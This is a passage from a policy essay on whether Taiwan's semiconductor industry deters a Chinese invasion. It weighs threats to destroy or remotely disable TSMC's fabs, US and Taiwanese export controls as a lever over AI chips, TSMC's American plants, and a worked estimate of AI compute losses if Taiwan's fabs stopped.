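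O'Brien and Colby mainly wanted to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands if deterrence failed, while McKinney and Harris want to prevent the invasion. Harris rejects an American threat to bomb the fabs because carrying it out would mean attacking a close friend and would amount to declaring war on China, which the strategy is meant to avoid. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, he adds that Taiwan's security should not depend on who occupies the White House. The 2021 article is less clear-cut than Harris suggests, since Taipei makes the public threat but the United States and Taiwan plan the scorched-earth strategy together.

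Chiu responded to Moulton's remark by saying that Taiwan's armed forces would not let the United States destroy TSMC. Hioe notes that Taiwanese media sympathetic to the Nationalist camp used the remark to question whether Taiwan could rely on Washington.

Beijing had encouraged such doubts for some time. Its Taiwan Affairs Office published a rebuttal of the article in December 2021. In February 2023 Chinese state media accounts began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan," and Qin Gang, then foreign minister, repeated the phrase a month later. McKinney and Harris suggest that the Party condemned their proposal because it does not want Taiwan to have its own deterrent. But the Party could equally have seen a chance to turn Taiwanese people against the United States, as Sacks believes.

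Sacks warns that talk of destroying Taiwan to save it could make people there less willing to resist. That would raise p, and an increase from 0.7 to 0.75 would add 8 to the value of attacking. Even if destruction were certain and D were 10, attacking would then be worth 0, and Beijing would attack. Sacks does not measure this effect, but even a small one could cancel the benefit of the threat.

### Remote disabling and McKinney's revision

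McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, favors a "soft kill," or disabling TSMC's EUV machines remotely, over physical destruction. McKinney was responding to a May 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML could shut down its machines remotely and that the Dutch government had run exercises on doing so. Taiwan's technology minister then implied that this could work on the machines in Taiwan. McKinney sees advantages over the original plan. The machines would stop at nearly the same time, nobody would trigger the destruction by accident, and the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more credible.

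The public evidence is thin. McKinney relies on the Bloomberg report and the minister's hint, and cites no public promise by the Dutch government to use the capability. He also warns that China could cut Taiwan's internet cables before invading, which might prevent a remote shutdown.

A remote shutdown might also be easier to undo than demolition. McKinney argues that the deterrent is most robust when it guarantees that invaders will never have working fabs. Yet he expects Chinese engineers to find ways around missing foreign support, and they might eventually get disabled machines working too. The shutdown would also spare production lines for older chips, which don't need EUV. The revision therefore probably raises q but lowers D. If q rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while D fell from 10 to 8, the expected loss would rise from 5 to 7.2, just enough to deter Beijing at the baseline values. McKinney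 claims only an improvement "on the margin," with a practical effect that is hard to measure.

The 2024 monograph and essay also reconsider what China has to lose. In 2021 the threat was mainly to take away chips that China was buying. Like Pham and Scholten, McKinney and Harris think that US export controls leave China with less to lose in a war, and they warn in the monograph that soon "nothing will be left to take away." This lowers D as well as S. But McKinney thinks the controls also make seizing the fabs more tempting, because China can't buy or make the best chips. The threat is now mainly meant to remove any hope of capturing a working industry.

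In the monograph, McKinney and Harris describe "scorched tech" as a possible stopgap until stronger deterrents are ready, including new American bombers that they expect around 2030. The case for a stopgap depends on how soon Beijing might attack. McKinney and Harris put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the upper end of a 51 to 80 percent range, but only 10 percent of the specialists in a survey they cite considered one likely. If those specialists are right, Taiwan has less reason to risk public distrust and lower morale for a modest gain in deterrence.

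## What each view implies for TSMC as a lever over AI

Governments already use TSMC as a lever over AI in peacetime. TSMC makes nearly every AI chip outside Huawei's supply chain, so whoever decides which designers it may serve and where the chips may go has influence over AI. Washington makes most of those decisions, even though the fabs are in Taiwan. How long it can keep making them depends partly on whether the chip industry deters a Chinese attack.

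### How the lever works

Washington has authority over TSMC because the company's fabs use American tools and software. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger recounts how the first Trump administration, in which he served, used the rule against Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended it to Chinese firms involved in supercomputing, military work or surveillance.

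A foundry sees a chip's design but not where the chip ends up, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the foundry. The bureau presumes that an advanced logic chip is meant for a data center, and therefore needs a license, unless the foundry can show otherwise or the bureau has cleared the chip's designer.

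Until a new rule ended the option on November 19, 2026, TSMC could show otherwise for some Chinese customers by checking a design's computing power and other technical features. TSMC then halted affected Chinese orders at 16nm and finer for customers without a US license, according to two unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). These customers can still order 28nm and 40nm chips if the chips need neither advanced packaging nor the fast memory used in AI processors. Another unnamed source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7nm process before the halt. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no mainland Chinese firm.

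The same rule, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts who may buy and rent the finished chips. Exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

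Taiwan's own controls are newer and narrower. In June 2025 it put 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, on an export control list, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). Taiwanese firms now need a permit to ship controlled goods to those entities. But selling AI chips to other Chinese buyers without American permission was not a crime in Taiwan. When the authorities made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

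Taipei has since promised to go further under a trade agreement with Washington. It plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its controlled exports and to jail smugglers for up to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taipei has been hesitant to use the lever on its own initiative. In 2025 it curbed chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its de facto embassy there, but backed down after two days.

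### Using the lever weakens the shield

If the silicon shield works, both the lever and the shield last as long as other countries depend on Taiwan's fabs. But using the lever against China weakens the shield because, as Pham and Scholten point out, export controls leave China with less to lose in a war. In the model of Beijing's choice, controls that cut the chip loss (S) from 20 to 10 are enough to change the choice from restraint to attack.

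American dependence doesn't shrink in the same way, and it still gives Washington a reason to intervene. Beijing's estimate of its chance of success would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.64 to make up for the 10 points that the controls remove. As Washington restricts chip sales further, Taiwan's protection depends more on Beijing believing that American forces would fight.

Pottinger's proposal would avoid some of this conflict. He would restrict chipmaking tools and their parts more than the chips themselves. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA buy power supplies and vacuum systems from American, European and Japanese firms. Without such parts, China would find it harder to make its own chips and would keep importing them, so it would still have something to lose in a war. Pottinger concedes that export controls tend to delay a rival rather than stop it, and that this strategy could cost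 allied firms a great deal. The strategy also deters China only while China can buy the chips, and the November rule makes that harder.

### China's move away from TSMC

*China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, July 2026) reported that China's own commerce ministry might bar Chinese companies from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. The American rule has since blocked some of that access.

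In early December, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, as quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026).

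Analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take 90 percent of China's AI accelerator market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. They could reach that share without making more chips if Nvidia leaves, so China could still face a shortage. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for only about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025.

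The lever therefore still works, in the sense that Chinese developers have fewer chips than they want. But they would lose less in a war now than they would have a few years ago.

### Hsiao's argument and the critics' view

Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in September 2026 that the AI race is raising Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist rule, regardless of the value of its chips. Hsiao takes the reported foundry ban as a sign that Beijing already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. A government that wanted to capture TSMC's capacity would be unlikely to wean its companies off it.

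American companies are moving the other way. Nvidia's next AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and AMD's competing system also depends on Taiwanese companies for packaging and assembly.

The evidence about American dependence is stronger than the evidence about Chinese motives. The foundry ban was only a proposal, and Huawei had lost access to TSMC years earlier. Beijing may be preparing to do without Taiwanese chips because Washington leaves it little choice, in which case the preparations are not evidence of how much it wants the fabs.

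If Hsiao and the shield's other critics are right that chips don't determine whether Beijing attacks, Washington can restrict chip sales without making an attack much more likely. It would then keep this lever for as long as military deterrence prevents an attack. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, sees a weakness in that deterrence. He told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's defense spending does not yet match its wealth or the danger it faces, as Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*.

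Politics could also remove the lever without a war. Before Trump's May summit with Xi, The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) warned against treating Taiwan as one more item to negotiate, alongside tariffs and rare earths. The historian Chris Miller noted in June that China had shown its leverage in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, according to Focus Taiwan. Washington has also often changed its own rules. The November rule formally rescinded a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that nobody enforced.

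### What demolition would do to the lever

Under the broken nest strategy, the lever could disappear in a day. If the threat deterred Beijing, the fabs would keep running and Washington would keep its influence over who gets the chips. If the threat failed and Taiwan destroyed the fabs, American AI developers would lose their main source of new chips, and TSMC's remaining Chinese customers would lose their supply at the same time. Huawei might then become the world's largest supplier of new AI chips for a while.

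The case for accepting that loss is that Beijing might otherwise take over the lever. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason warn that control of TSMC could end Chinese AI developers' shortage of computing power. This assumes the engineers stay at work and foreign suppliers keep delivering, and both are doubtful. Demolition wouldn't stop Chinese AI development. Yadav and Reason think a developer with government support could train leading models on older chips, such as those SMIC makes, for at most 10 to 20 times the cost.

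### TSMC's plants in the United States

Moving production abroad could let the United States keep this lever over AI even if Taiwan's fabs stopped. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Officials in his administration have demanded 40 percent by 2028, according to the Stimson Center. Under a January 2026 deal, Taiwanese chip companies are to increase financing for their American operations by $500 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026).

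The deal also uses import duties to push production to the United States. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant there, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special duties on chips (Diamond, 2026, *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade*). Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company that makes 100 wafers in Arizona could then import 150 duty-free, so 40 percent of the total would be American-made, the share officials have demanded.

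Production is far behind these targets. TSMC's Arizona site made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Feith dismisses rumors that the United States will no longer need Taiwan within 18 months, and expects heavy dependence for many years. Permits and labor rules slow construction, and Hsiao also cites a water shortage. The Stimson Center thinks the United States could eventually match Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, but this would probably take decades.

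Feith wants the move to go faster and to include packaging and circuit boards, because without them an American fab offers little insurance against a war. The objection is that moving production would remove a reason to defend Taiwan. The Stimson Center reports that some prominent Americans say openly that the island's fate won't matter once enough production has moved, and that such talk deeply unsettles people in Taiwan and helps pro-Beijing politicians. Chinese state media have picked up the theme, with an analyst in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) warning that Taiwan could go from a "high-tech island" to a "hollowed-out island."

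Miller calls the charge that TSMC's American plants are hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry a flawed political weapon, because the industry is doing better than ever. He is right about the present, since growing demand has let TSMC expand in both Taiwan and the United States. But the objection concerns a later stage, when American plants could replace Taiwanese ones, and today's boom is weak evidence about that. For the next few years, the American plants are too small to secure TSMC as a lever over AI or to make Taiwan dispensable. Talk of abandoning Taiwan can still weaken deterrence in the meantime if Beijing believes it.

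### A year without Taiwan's fabs

A rough calculation shows who would lose more if TSMC's chip and packaging plants in Taiwan stopped for a year. Suppose the world would normally add 100 units of AI computing capacity in that year. If Huawei keeps its 2025 share, it supplies 6 units, all to Chinese buyers. The other 94 come through Taiwan, because even the Arizona wafers need packaging there. For simplicity, all buyers outside China count as American.

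The main unknown is how much of China's new capacity comes from its own suppliers. The table uses the analysts' forecast of 90 percent and, for comparison, an invented figure of 50 percent. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so the last two rows compare total capacity at the end of the year, assuming each side starts with as much capacity as it would normally add in a year.

| | China supplies 50% of its own needs | China supplies 90% of its own needs |
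|---|---|---|
| Normal new capacity, American | 88 | 93.3 |
| Normal new capacity, Chinese | 12 | 6.7 |
| New capacity without Taiwan, American | 0 | 0 |
| New capacity without Taiwan, Chinese | 6 | 6 |
| American loss of new capacity | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese loss of new capacity | 50% | 10% |
| American lead after a normal year | 7.3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| American lead after the stoppage | 4.9 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

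American developers would lose almost all their new capacity, and Chinese developers would lose between a tenth and a half of theirs. The American loss would be a little smaller than the table shows, since some buyers would have unused chips in stock and other foundries could make a few. The Chinese loss would be larger if Chinese companies still rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centers.

The American lead would shrink by a third to a half. The result also depends on Huawei maintaining its output during a war. Chinese toolmakers need foreign parts, as Pottinger's examples show, and sanctions could cut off that supply. If Huawei's output fell by half, the American lead after the stoppage would be 5.9 to 1 in the first case and 9.7 to 1 in the second.

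### Would Beijing gain from halting TSMC?

The calculation supports part of the warning by Powers-Riggs and Bresnick about America's lead in AI, since a stoppage would hurt American developers far more than Chinese ones. But China would also end the year with fewer chips than it would have without one. Beijing would gain only if it cared more about its position relative to the United States than about its own progress. Even then, China would need much longer than a year to close the gap.

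Hsiao's reasoning doesn't rule out this motive. A government that wanted to stop the fabs rather than capture them would have good reason to reduce its companies' reliance on TSMC. But that policy also makes sense as a response to American export controls, so it isn't evidence of a plan to halt TSMC.

In the model, the fabs would stop whether or not the invasion succeeded, so any gain to Beijing relative to the United States offsets its chip loss, S. If Beijing valued the damage to American AI at 4, its net chip loss would fall from 10 to 6, and attacking would be worth 6 instead of 2. A gain of 4 is small compared with a war cost of 40 and could matter only in a close decision. Beijing could also try to halt TSMC with a blockade or sabotage, which might do China less harm than an invasion but would still risk war with the United States, the country that depends most on the fabs.

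A threat to destroy the fabs is a weak deterrent against a government that wants to set back American AI, because destroying them would help do that. If Beijing put the harm to China from permanent destruction at 10, and the benefit of setting back American AI also at 10, the threat would add no deterrence.

American plants would be a better answer. If the United States reached Trump's 50 percent target for AI chips, including packaging, both sides would lose half their new capacity in a stoppage in the first case of the table, and the American lead would stay at 7.3 to 1. In the second case, the 14 to 1 lead would fall to about 11 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. Beijing would have much less to gain from stopping the fabs in Taiwan. But if the Stimson Center is right about the pace, that protection won't exist by 2029.
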